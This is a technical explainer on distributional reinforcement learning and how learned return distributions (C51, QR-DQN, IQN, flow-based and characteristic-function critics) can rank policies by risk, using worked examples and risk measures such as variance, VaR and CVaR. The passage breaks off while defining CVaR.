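# Distributional Reinforcement Learning as a Basis for Ranking Policies by Risk

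## Policies, returns and what an average hides

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that makes a series of decisions) learns from numerical rewards which decisions to make. Most methods judge a way of acting by the average total reward it brings. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict every total that a way of acting could produce and the probability of each. This extra information matters most to people who worry about bad outcomes, because two ways of acting can have the same average but very different worst cases. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023), the first comprehensive book on the subject, covers applications in fields including finance, robotics and computational neuroscience.

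### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, a discount factor, and a probability distribution over starting states.

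Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel across a river. It starts at the depot, where its two actions are to take the ring road or the bridge. Either action gives a reward of −1 for fuel. The ring road is slow but dependable, and the delivery gives a reward of 6. The bridge is clear with probability 0.7, in which case the delivery gives a reward of 10. With probability 0.3 the bridge is jammed, the parcel arrives too late, and the delivery gives no reward. The states are the depot, the ring road, the clear bridge, the jammed bridge and the end of the run. Only the transition onto the bridge involves chance.

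"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state and reward, so the earlier history adds nothing. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that sees its current camera image but has no reading of its own speed. Two identical images can then lead to different next states after the same action, so the image alone is not enough to define the state. The delivery robot would have a similar problem if jams were more common at rush hour, and its designer would have to include the time of day in the state. Whether a problem is Markov therefore depends a good deal on how the designer defines the state.

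A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ means the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both "always take the bridge" and "toss a coin at the depot" are policies.

The return is the total reward of one run, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

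With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present, but the sum stays finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. At the same discount factor, the ring road gives the robot a return of $-1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 4.4$ on every run. The bridge gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ on a clear day and $-1$ on a bad one.

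The expected return is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by probability. For the bridge that is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 5.3$. This is more than 4.4, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes the bridge, even though it wastes its fuel three days in ten.

### The ordinary Bellman equation

The expected return from a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the value of that state, $V^\pi(s)$. One way to find it is to run the policy many times to the end and average the results, which is slow when runs are long. The alternative, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s, starts from the fact that a return contains another return inside it. The total from now on equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next step on. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

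$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a,\,s',\,r} \pi(a \mid s)\; p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\bigr]$$

Here $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the rewards and states that might follow.

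For the robot, we calculate backwards from the end. The clear bridge is worth 10 and the jammed bridge 0, which makes 7 on average. Under the bridge policy the depot is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 5.3$, the same figure as before. The only information about the bridge used in the depot calculation is its average, 7. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an agent that uses only averages needs only one number per state.

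In most applications the agent does not know the transition probabilities. It tries an action, sees a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and moves its estimate for the old state slightly towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is itself an estimate. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) write that the agent must "learn a guess from a guess", a phrase they borrow from the textbook writers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto.

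All this evaluates a policy that somebody has already fixed. To find the best one, the agent works with a second form of the equation, in which the highest-scoring action replaces the average over the policy's actions:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma V^*(s') \,\bigr]$$

The underlying idea is the principle of optimality, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes as the rule that optimal plans are optimal in every subproblem. If the best plan from the depot crosses the bridge, then the rest of that plan is also best for an agent that starts on the bridge. Bista notes that, under standard assumptions, a discounted problem without a time limit always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. Both results concern the average return and may fail when some other feature of the return determines which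 policy is best.

### The return distribution

Fix a policy and a starting state, and the return is still a random quantity. Write it $Z^\pi(s)$. Its return distribution is the list of returns the policy can produce from that state, with their probabilities, and the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the mean of that distribution. (Bellemare and colleagues called it the "value distribution" in 2017. The name is unlucky, because it also suits a quite different object, the agent's beliefs about what a policy's average return is.)

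There are two standard ways to write a distribution down. The cumulative distribution function gives, for each number $y$, the probability that the return is at most $y$:

$$F(y) = \Pr(Z \le y)$$

For the bridge policy, $F$ is 0 below $-1$, then 0.3 from $-1$ up to 8, and 1 from 8 onwards. The quantile function turns this round. It takes a level $q$ between 0 and 1 and gives the return that the policy fails to exceed with that probability. Since $F$ can jump, the exact definition takes the smallest return at which $F$ has reached the level:

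$$F^{-1}(q) = \inf\{\, y : F(y) \ge q \,\}$$

The bridge policy's quantile function is $-1$ at levels up to 0.3 and 8 at higher levels. Levels go from the worst runs to the best, so the worst cases are at the left end of the function. The function's average over all levels is the expected return, which is again $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times 8 = 5.3$.

Suppose one policy always returns 5, while another tosses a fair coin for 0 or 10. Both have an expected return of 5, so an agent that predicts only averages has no basis for preferring either. Their quantile functions, however, differ at every level. The first policy's is always 5, while the coin toss's is 0 up to level one half, which covers the worst half of its outcomes, and 10 above that.

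Ranking policies by average return can also mislead a cautious user. Bista describes a drone that serves as a flying mobile-phone mast and can either hover where it is or move towards a group of users who need a very reliable connection. In eight simulated runs, hovering returned 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, a mean of 10. Moving returned −10, 6, 8, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a mean of 10.5. Moving therefore ranks higher by mean, but hovering ranks much higher by 0.1 quantile, at 8 against −10. With only eight runs, though, the 0.1 quantile is the worst run, so the quantile ranking depends on a single observation. Without that run, moving averages about 13.4.

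Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with the expected return. Maximising it can mean accepting rare, very large losses, and a few outliers in the observed rewards can push an estimate of it far from the true value. To address both problems, they estimated the distribution of returns first and chose the criterion afterwards.

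Somebody still has to make that choice, because the distribution alone does not determine which policy is better. A person who owes 8 by tonight will sensibly prefer the toss to the sure 5, but most people whose rent depends on the money will prefer the 5. A risk measure is a rule that reduces each distribution to one number, such as the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, so that policies can be ranked.

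### Where the idea comes from

The study of return distributions is much older than deep learning. Bellemare and colleagues trace it to work by Jaquette in 1973 and Sobel in 1982, and call the distributional view almost as old as Bellman's equation. In 1987 Chung and Sobel set out equations for the distribution functions of discounted reward and analysed them with fixed-point theory, the mathematics of procedures that settle on an answer when repeated. In the second part of their paper, they addressed attitudes to risk by maximising the average of an exponential function of the reward instead of the average reward.

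In machine learning, Dearden and colleagues published a Bayesian method in 1998 for estimating the return distribution. Morimura and colleagues call this work seminal. Several methods of the following decade used the mean and variance and assumed that returns follow a bell curve. In 2010, Morimura's group dropped that assumption, extended the Bellman equation from the average to the full distribution, and gave an algorithm that stores a set of sample returns for each state. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012), a companion paper, fitted curves of a fixed shape, such as the bell curve, instead of storing samples. The purpose of both methods was to handle risk.

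The approach became prominent in 2017 through its results on Atari video games. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos trained a deep network to predict the distribution of returns, and their algorithm, later called C51, set the best scores of the time on a number of games. Their agent still chose the action with the highest predicted average return. The scores were good evidence that predicting distributions helps an agent learn, but they don't show whether the predicted tails were accurate enough to rank policies by risk.

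### Chance and ignorance

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in outcomes that would remain even if the agent had a perfect model of the environment. For example, the delivery robot may have the exact probability of a jam on the bridge, three in ten, but it still cannot predict whether there will be one today.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment, and more data could reduce it. A robot that has crossed the bridge twice, both times without trouble, can hardly tell whether jams occur three times in ten or three times in a hundred.

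*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy itself. Learning can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025). A policy's return distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty by definition. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it describes the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment.

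The return distribution that an agent learns also reflects the learner. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at MIT, Bellemare (2023) lists things that can make returns spread out, including noise in the agent's movements and in the environment, limited sensors, the network's approximations and changes in the policy during training. The last two have more to do with the learner than with the world.

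### Three questions about ranking by risk

Asking whether learned return distributions can rank policies by risk means asking three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

One question is whether the distributions rank a fixed set of policies correctly. Suppose an engineer has a few finished controllers for the same robot and wants to know which has the worst bad runs. Each controller has one return distribution from the start of the run, and nothing changes during the comparison, so the difficulty is estimating the tails accurately enough. Estimation can fail even in the coin example. Three tosses all come up 10 with probability one in eight, and an engineer who saw only those three would rank the gamble above the sure 5 on any criterion.

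An agent that chooses each action by a risk measure may not end up with the best-ranked policy. In each state, such an agent compares the predicted return distributions of all the actions and takes the action whose distribution scores best. When the score is the average return, the principle of optimality guarantees that these choices add up to an optimal plan. For a measure of the tail, the guarantee needs a new argument and may not hold, because what the agent has already earned can change how much a further loss matters. For example, a robot that has already earned 20 can toss the coin and be sure of finishing with at least 20, but a robot that has just lost 10 cannot.

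A learned distribution may not show whether its spread comes from chance or from what the agent does not know. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while a trick coin has the same face on both sides but the agent does not know which face. For the first toss, the sensible prediction for either coin is a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Over a hundred tosses without discounting, the fair coin's return will almost certainly be between 350 and 650, while the trick coin's will be either 0 or 1,000, and the first toss reveals which.

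## How an agent learns a return distribution

An agent could estimate a policy's return distribution from many complete runs. Most distributional algorithms instead extend the Bellman equation from averages to whole distributions. They estimate the distribution for one state from the estimates for the states that can follow it.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z^\pi(s,a)$ stand for the random return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The distributional Bellman equation is

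$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma\, Z^\pi(S',A')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ the next state and $A'$ the action that the policy takes there. Capital letters mark random quantities. Chance enters the right-hand side through the reward, through the move to the next state and action, and through everything that happens afterwards.

The $D$ over the equals sign means that the two sides are equal in distribution. They take the same values with the same probabilities, but they can differ on any particular occasion. For example, two separate flips of a fair coin are equal in distribution, yet they give different results half the time.

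The right-hand side combines the return distributions of the possible next states. Multiplying every return by $\gamma$ squeezes each distribution towards zero, and adding the reward shifts it. The resulting distributions are then mixed in proportion to the probabilities of the next states. For the delivery robot that takes the bridge, the return is always 10 from the clear bridge and always 0 from the jammed bridge. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 9 and 0, and subtracting the fuel cost gives 8 and −1. The mixture is 8 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, as expected. The ordinary equation averages at this last step and gives 5.3, a return that no run produces.

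### Why the estimates converge for a fixed policy

The agent starts with some guess at the distribution for every state and action, and repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. To ask whether the guesses approach the truth, we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between two quantile functions:

$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \bigl|\,F^{-1}(q) - G^{-1}(q)\,\bigr|\,dq$$

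A sure return of 5 and a fair toss for 0 or 10 are 5 apart at every level, so their distance is 5.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the update is a $\gamma$-contraction in this distance. If any two sets of guesses are each updated once, the largest difference between them across all states and actions becomes at most $\gamma$ times what it was. This is because squeezing multiplies every gap by $\gamma$, adding the same reward to both sides leaves the gaps unchanged, and mixing several pairs of distributions produces a pair no further apart than the pair that was furthest apart.

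The true return distributions satisfy the equation, so the update does not change them. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any guess and the true distributions by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds remove more than nine tenths of the error.

The proof depends on the choice of distance, and it does not work for total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. One update with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9 turns them into certain returns of 0 and 0.9. These are closer together but still have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is still 1. Chung and Sobel had already shown in 1987 that the update does not contract in total variation.

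### What goes wrong when the policy changes too

An agent that is still looking for the best policy uses the same update, but assumes that in the next state it will take the action with the highest average return. The averages still converge to those of an optimal policy, but the distributions may not, because policies with the same average return can have different distributions.

Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two states. The agent always moves from the first to the second, where it can take a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions return 0 on average, so both are optimal. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by assuming it will gamble whenever it estimates a certain return of 0 from the first state, and that it will take the safe action otherwise. Its estimate for the first state then alternates between the two distributions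 forever, while the average stays at 0.

That tie-breaking rule is contrived, and Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour arises in practice. But near-ties also cause trouble. Adding 0.01 to both outcomes of the gamble makes it the only optimal action. An agent whose estimates of those outcomes are 0.02 too low will calculate an average of −0.01 for the gamble and select the safe action instead. Its next estimate for the first state is a certain return of 0, when the true return is either 1.01 or −0.99. A single update has increased the error in Wasserstein distance from 0.02 to 1.

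If only one policy is optimal, the learned return distributions eventually converge. If several are optimal, the agent treats them as interchangeable because their average returns are equal, but a cautious user would not. Comparisons of the distributions' tails are much more reliable when the policy is fixed before its distribution is learned.

### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so a practical algorithm must describe it with finitely many numbers. An obvious choice is a list of possible returns with a probability for each. C51 fixes 51 possible returns in advance, called support points, and learns their probabilities. It cannot assign probability to any other return. In the Atari experiments, the support points ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4.

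Bellemare and colleagues built C51 on DQN (the deep Q-network), an earlier agent that learned Atari games from screen images by predicting one average return per action. C51's network produces 51 scores per action instead, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The agent then learns from each recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward $r$ and a next state, as follows:

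1. It computes the average return of every action in the next state and picks the action with the highest one. An older copy of the network supplies the probabilities $p_j$ of that action's support points $z_j$, which keeps the target steady while the network changes.
2. It moves every support point to $r + \gamma z_j$, and cuts off any value that falls outside the range. The probabilities travel with the points.
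3. The moved points rarely coincide with the original ones, so the agent shares out each probability between the two nearest support points. The closer a support point is, the more it receives. This step is the projection.
4. It adjusts the network so that the prediction for the old state and action comes closer to the projected target.

The projection matters for risk because it can make a certain return look uncertain. Suppose the support points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the return from the next state is certain to be 2. The target is then certain to be $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, which is not a support point. It lies 0.8 of the way from 2 to 3, so the projection gives probability 0.2 to 2 and 0.8 to 3. This preserves the average, $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 2.8$, but the projected distribution now has a 0.2 probability of a return of only 2.

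The blur widens one step further back. If the transition from the preceding state also gives a reward of 1, that state's true return is always $1 + 0.9 \times 2.8 = 3.52$. The projected estimate is 2 with probability 0.04, 3 with probability 0.40 and 4 with probability 0.56. Its mean is still exactly right, but it gives a small probability to a return of 2, a poor outcome that cannot happen.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the projection preserves the average if the targets lie within the range of the support points. Outside that range, it preserves neither the average nor the tail. If the lowest support point is −10, C51 records a loss of 50 as a loss of 10, so the error can make a policy look safer as well as riskier.

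The blur from the fixed grid probably shows in C51's Atari predictions. Many of the learned distributions looked like bell curves, even though Bellemare and colleagues used a deterministic version of the games, where one might expect predictions concentrated on one or two returns. The researchers attributed the bell shapes to the grid.

### The loss, and why it is not the Wasserstein distance

For the final step, C51 minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If the projected target gives probability $m_i$ to support point $i$ and the network predicts $p_i$, it is

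$$\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, p) = \sum_i m_i \log \frac{m_i}{p_i}$$

Since convergence rests on the Wasserstein distance, it would seem natural to minimise that instead. The difficulty is that the agent sees one next state at a time. Suppose the robot only has to learn the probability $\mu$ of a jam on the bridge. On a clear day, the Wasserstein distance between what happened (no jam) and the prediction is $\mu$. On a jammed day it is $1 - \mu$. With jams three days in ten, the average is

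$$0.7\,\mu + 0.3\,(1 - \mu) = 0.3 + 0.4\,\mu$$

which is smallest at $\mu = 0$. By minimising this quantity, the robot would learn that jams never happen. The Kullback-Leibler loss averages to $-0.3 \log \mu - 0.7 \log(1-\mu)$, apart from terms that do not involve $\mu$, and is smallest at the correct value of 0.3.

This leaves a gap between the algorithm and the theory. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed it by using the Cramér distance, which is the square root of the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all returns. The projection picks the distribution on the support points that is closest to the target by this distance. An update followed by a projection shrinks the Cramér distance by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so for a fixed policy the procedure has a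 unique end point.

That end point differs from the true distribution, but Rowland and colleagues bound the difference. If all returns lie within the range, the squared Cramér distance between the two is at most the spacing of the support points divided by $1 - \gamma$, so a fine enough grid makes the error as small as desired. At C51's spacing of 0.4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the bound is 40, which guarantees nothing because the squared distance between two distributions on a range of width 20 can never exceed 20.

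Rowland and colleagues also proved that learning from sampled steps converges if the agent stores a separate distribution for every state and action and mixes a little of the target into the old estimate at each update. C51 does neither, so the proof does not cover it. Rowland and colleagues left open whether the Kullback-Leibler version converges, which Kastner and colleagues studied in 2025.

### What the Atari scores measured

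In the 2017 experiments, C51 beat a fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 Atari games after 50 million frames of training, a quarter of the usual amount. C51 chose the action with the highest average return, so its estimates of the tails could have been badly wrong without lowering its scores, as long as the averages ranked the actions correctly.

To investigate why predicting a distribution helps, Lyle and colleagues compared ordinary and distributional learners that received exactly the same experience. They proved that when the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, many distributional updates produce the same averages as the ordinary update at every step, so the two agents behave identically. The same is true of some updates when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. In a small grid world, one distributional learner exactly matched ordinary Q-learning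 (the method on which DQN is based) when both used the same random seed.

On CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, C51 generally did better than DQN during training when both used a small neural network, but their final scores were the same. When fixed features replaced the network, DQN's counterpart learned faster. Lyle and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from better learning in the early layers of a deep network. On this account, the extra predictions mainly provide a richer training signal, and an agent can benefit from them even if the tails of the predicted distribution are inaccurate.

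### Quantile regression: fixed probabilities, learned returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which reverses C51's approach by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. For each state and action, it learns $N$ returns $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ and gives each a probability of $1/N$. The returns can take any value, so nobody has to choose a range in advance.

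Write $\tau$ for the level of a quantile. QR-DQN estimates the quantiles at the levels

$$\tau_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{N}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Each learned return represents a band of width $1/N$ of the quantile function, and the quantile at the middle of the band is the single value with the smallest Wasserstein error. With $N = 4$, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For the bridge policy, whose quantile function is −1 up to level 0.3 and 8 above it, the correct values are −1, 8, 8 and 8. These values give a bad run a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.3 and raise the average from 5.3 to 5.75, so this approximation, unlike C51's projection, does not preserve the average. With the 200 quantiles used in the Atari experiments, the lowest level is 0.0025, so a disaster with probability 0.002 does not appear in the learned returns even if every quantile is exactly right.

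The learning rule is short. The agent observes a reward $r$ and a next state, draws one return $z'$ at random from its estimates for that state, and updates every $\theta_i$ for the old state:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\bigl(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}[\,r + \gamma z' < \theta_i\,]\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and the bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If the target $r + \gamma z'$ lies above the estimate, the estimate rises by $\eta\tau_i$. If the target lies below, the estimate falls by $\eta(1 - \tau_i)$. (In practice the agent uses all the next state's returns as targets, which is less noisy than drawing one.)

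To see where this settles, let $F(\theta)$ be the probability that a target lies below the current estimate $\theta$. The average movement per update is

$$\eta\,\bigl[\,(1 - F(\theta))\,\tau - F(\theta)\,(1 - \tau)\,\bigr] = \eta\,\bigl[\,\tau - F(\theta)\,\bigr]$$

The expected update is positive when too few targets lie below the estimate $\theta$, negative when too many do, and zero when $F(\theta) = \tau$, that is, when $\theta$ is the $\tau$-quantile. When $\theta$ is the 0.1-quantile, the estimate rises by 0.1 of a step nine times in ten and falls by 0.9 of a step once in ten, so the changes cancel on average.

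When a quantile lies at a jump in the distribution, its estimate settles at the jump. For example, if the current estimate of the bridge policy's 0.125-quantile is 4, three targets in ten lie below it, so it moves by an average of $0.125 - 0.3 = -0.175$ steps per update. It keeps falling until it drops below −1, where all targets lie above it and it rises again. It ends up fluctuating around −1, the correct value, and the fluctuations die down if the step size shrinks over time.

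The size of an update does not depend on how far the target is from the estimate, so a target one point below the estimate moves it as far as a target a thousand points below. A single extreme reward therefore cannot move the estimates far, but an estimate that starts far from its quantile needs many updates to reach it.

The same rule comes from a loss function. With $u$ for the target minus the estimate, the quantile regression loss is

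$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\bigl(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u < 0]\bigr)$$

and the update takes one step down its slope. Economists had long used this loss. It gives the right direction on average even from single samples, so it avoids the mistake that would make the robot forget about jams. Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, an update followed by a move to the mid-band quantiles is a $\gamma$-contraction in a stricter form of the Wasserstein distance, which takes the largest gap between the quantile functions instead of the average gap. The estimates therefore have a unique end point, although approximation at every step can leave it some way from the true quantiles.

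They tested the rule in a grid world with wind, in which one move in ten went in a random direction. They fixed the policy and took the reference distribution from 1,000 complete runs. Over 10,000 training episodes, the Wasserstein distance between 32 learned quantiles and the reference fell as the theory predicts.

The version of QR-DQN that scored better on Atari used a modified loss, the quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and so has no kink at zero. This distorts estimates of the tails, because an estimate trained with a quadratic loss does not settle at a quantile. For example, if a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its true 0.25 quantile is 0. With the quadratic part extending to errors of size 1, as in QR-DQN, the estimate $\theta$ settles where $0.25\,(1 - \theta) = 0.75\,\theta$, at 0.25, which makes the lower tail look better than it is. The effect fades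 when returns are spread over a range much wider than 1.

QR-DQN's best scores during training reached a median of 211% of the human score across the 57 games, compared with 178% for C51. Like C51, QR-DQN chose its actions by their average return.

### IQN: any level on request

QR-DQN estimates the return at a fixed set of quantile levels. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced a network, IQN, that takes the level $\tau$ as an input along with the state. For each action, it outputs an estimate $Z_\tau(s,a)$ of the return at that level. One network thus represents the whole quantile function, which a user can evaluate at any level.

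IQN keeps most of DQN's network, including the part that converts the screen image into a list of features. It adds a small part that converts the level $\tau$ into a list of the same length. This part computes the 64 cosines $\cos(\pi i \tau)$ for $i = 0, \dots, 63$, forms learned weighted sums of them and sets negative results to zero. The network then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and its final layers turn the product into one return per action. Multiplying the lists lets a change of level have a different effect in a dangerous position than in a safe one.

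For each training step, the agent draws $N$ levels $\tau_i$ for the current state and, independently, $N'$ levels $\tau'_j$ for the next one, all uniformly between 0 and 1. It compares every pair:

$$\delta_{ij} = r + \gamma\, Z_{\tau'_j}(s', a^*) - Z_{\tau_i}(s,a)$$

where $a^*$ is the action that scores best in the next state, normally by its average over a sample of levels. The loss applies the quantile Huber loss $\rho^\kappa_\tau$ to all the pairs, where $\kappa$ is the size of error up to which it is quadratic:

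$$L = \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N'} \rho^{\kappa}_{\tau_i}(\delta_{ij})$$

In tests on six games, eight levels on each side gave most of the benefit. Dabney and colleagues had expected an agent with only one level on each side to perform close to DQN, but it eventually scored about three times as much.

The network can estimate the return quantile at any level, but the estimates are not equally reliable. Only one training level in a thousand falls below 0.001, so estimates there depend on few updates and on extrapolation from higher levels. The loss also does not require the output to rise with $\tau$, so the estimated 0.01-quantile can exceed the estimated 0.02-quantile.

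Dabney and colleagues also tried IQN with several risk measures on the six games, but for the full set of 57 they used agents that maximised the average return.

### Flows and characteristic functions

Newer work replaces the fixed list of points with a flow-based critic, where the critic is the part of an agent that predicts returns. It starts from a random number and moves it in small steps until it becomes a sample of the return. A network learns the velocity of this movement. In the basic method, training pairs a random starting number $z_0$ with a target return $y$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the velocity $y - z_0$ at that point. After training, the returns produced from many random starting numbers represent the distribution.

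If noise values are paired with returns at random, the same noise value can be matched with a low return in one update and a high one in the next, and a network that averages over both blurs separate outcomes together. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the noise values and the returns, then pairs them in order from lowest to highest. A noise value then works like a quantile level, and under a smoothness condition on the network, the loss controls the Wasserstein distance to the target.

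When transitions are random, the method understates the spread of returns. Each recorded step contains only one next state, so the method never sorts the returns from the alternative next states together. Groom and colleagues note that the critic instead learns the average of the next states' quantile functions. For the robot's recorded bridge crossings, that average would be $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 5.3$ at every quantile level, which would hide the risk of a jam. Collecting several next states for the same state and action would fix this, but few data sets contain them.

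Another line of work applies a Bellman equation to the partly moved numbers as well as to the finished returns, so that each recorded step teaches the network more. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, used the ordinary distributional equation at every stage of the movement. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Forcing*, showed that this is wrong at the start, where the number is still pure noise with a variance of 1. Multiplying it by $\gamma$ reduces the variance to $\gamma^2$, so the two sides of the equation cannot match. Their corrected version puts the missing noise back:

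$$Z_t(s,a) \overset{D}{=} t\,R + \gamma\, Z_t(S',A') + (1 - t)\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\; \varepsilon$$

$t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the return), and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard bell curve. At $t = 1$ the correction disappears, leaving the usual equation. Zheng and colleagues report that the distributions of earlier flow critics often collapsed towards a single value, which would make them useless for comparing tails, and that the correction prevents this.

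Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues (2026), in *φTD*, keep a list of returns and probabilities but learn both together, which neither C51 nor QR-DQN can do. They compare distributions through their characteristic functions, $\varphi(\omega) = \mathbb{E}[e^{i\omega Z}]$. For each frequency $\omega$, this is the average of a wave of that frequency over the possible returns, and the values at all frequencies together determine the distribution completely. A step with reward $r$ has a simple effect:

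$$\varphi_{\text{target}}(\omega) = e^{i\omega r}\,\varphi_{\text{next}}(\gamma\omega)$$

The agent samples frequencies and reduces the squared difference between the predicted and target values of the characteristic function at those frequencies. If it weights each frequency by $1/\omega^2$, the total over all frequencies is proportional to the squared Cramér distance, so it doesn't need a separate projection. Instead of single points, the list can contain bell curves or other shapes with a known characteristic function.

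Mousseau and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of reward distribution that they constructed. Learning returns and probabilities together gave the smallest Wasserstein error on two of them, while keeping the probabilities equal worked better on the other two. They attribute this to the limited data, since a more flexible description can fit the true distribution more closely but is harder to estimate.

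## How a risk measure turns distributions into a ranking

Return distributions have no natural order. The most common way to rank them is by a risk measure (Marthe, 2026, *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*). Three policies serve as an example throughout. Steady always returns 5, Mixed returns 9 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and Gamble returns 12 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The example assumes the user knows these distributions exactly, so any difference in ranking comes from the risk measure and not from estimation errors.

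### Mean and variance

The mean, $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, which ignores spread, is 5 for Steady, 7.2 for Mixed and 8.8 for Gamble.

The oldest correction subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, the weight on variance. The variances are 0, 12.96 and 92.16, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ Mixed ranks first with 5.9 and Gamble falls to −0.4. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) lists related criteria, such as the highest mean among policies whose variance stays under a limit, and the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation.

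Variance counts deviations above the mean the same as those below it, so penalizing it can produce absurd rankings. Suppose one Steady run in ten earns a bonus of 100. No run is worse than before, but the variance rises from 0 to 900. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the score drops from 5 to $15 - 90 = -75$.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a single quantile:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = F^{-1}(\alpha)$$

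At level 0.15, VaR gives 5 for Steady, 0 for Mixed and 12 for Gamble. Gamble ranks first because its disaster occurs in only one run in ten, which is less than the level. VaR does not depend on how bad the returns below the quantile are, so Gamble would still score 12 if the disaster were a loss of 20,000 instead of 20. Marthe mentions that people gave this insensitivity as one reason for VaR's failure in the 2008 financial crisis.

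Definitions of VaR also differ where the quantile function jumps. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) defines VaR as the smallest return at which the cumulative probability reaches $\alpha$, as in the formula above. Marthe uses the smallest return at which the cumulative probability exceeds $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Gamble's VaR is −20 by the first definition and 12 by the second.

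CVaR (conditional value-at-risk) averages all the quantiles up to the level, which makes it the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(q)\,dq$$

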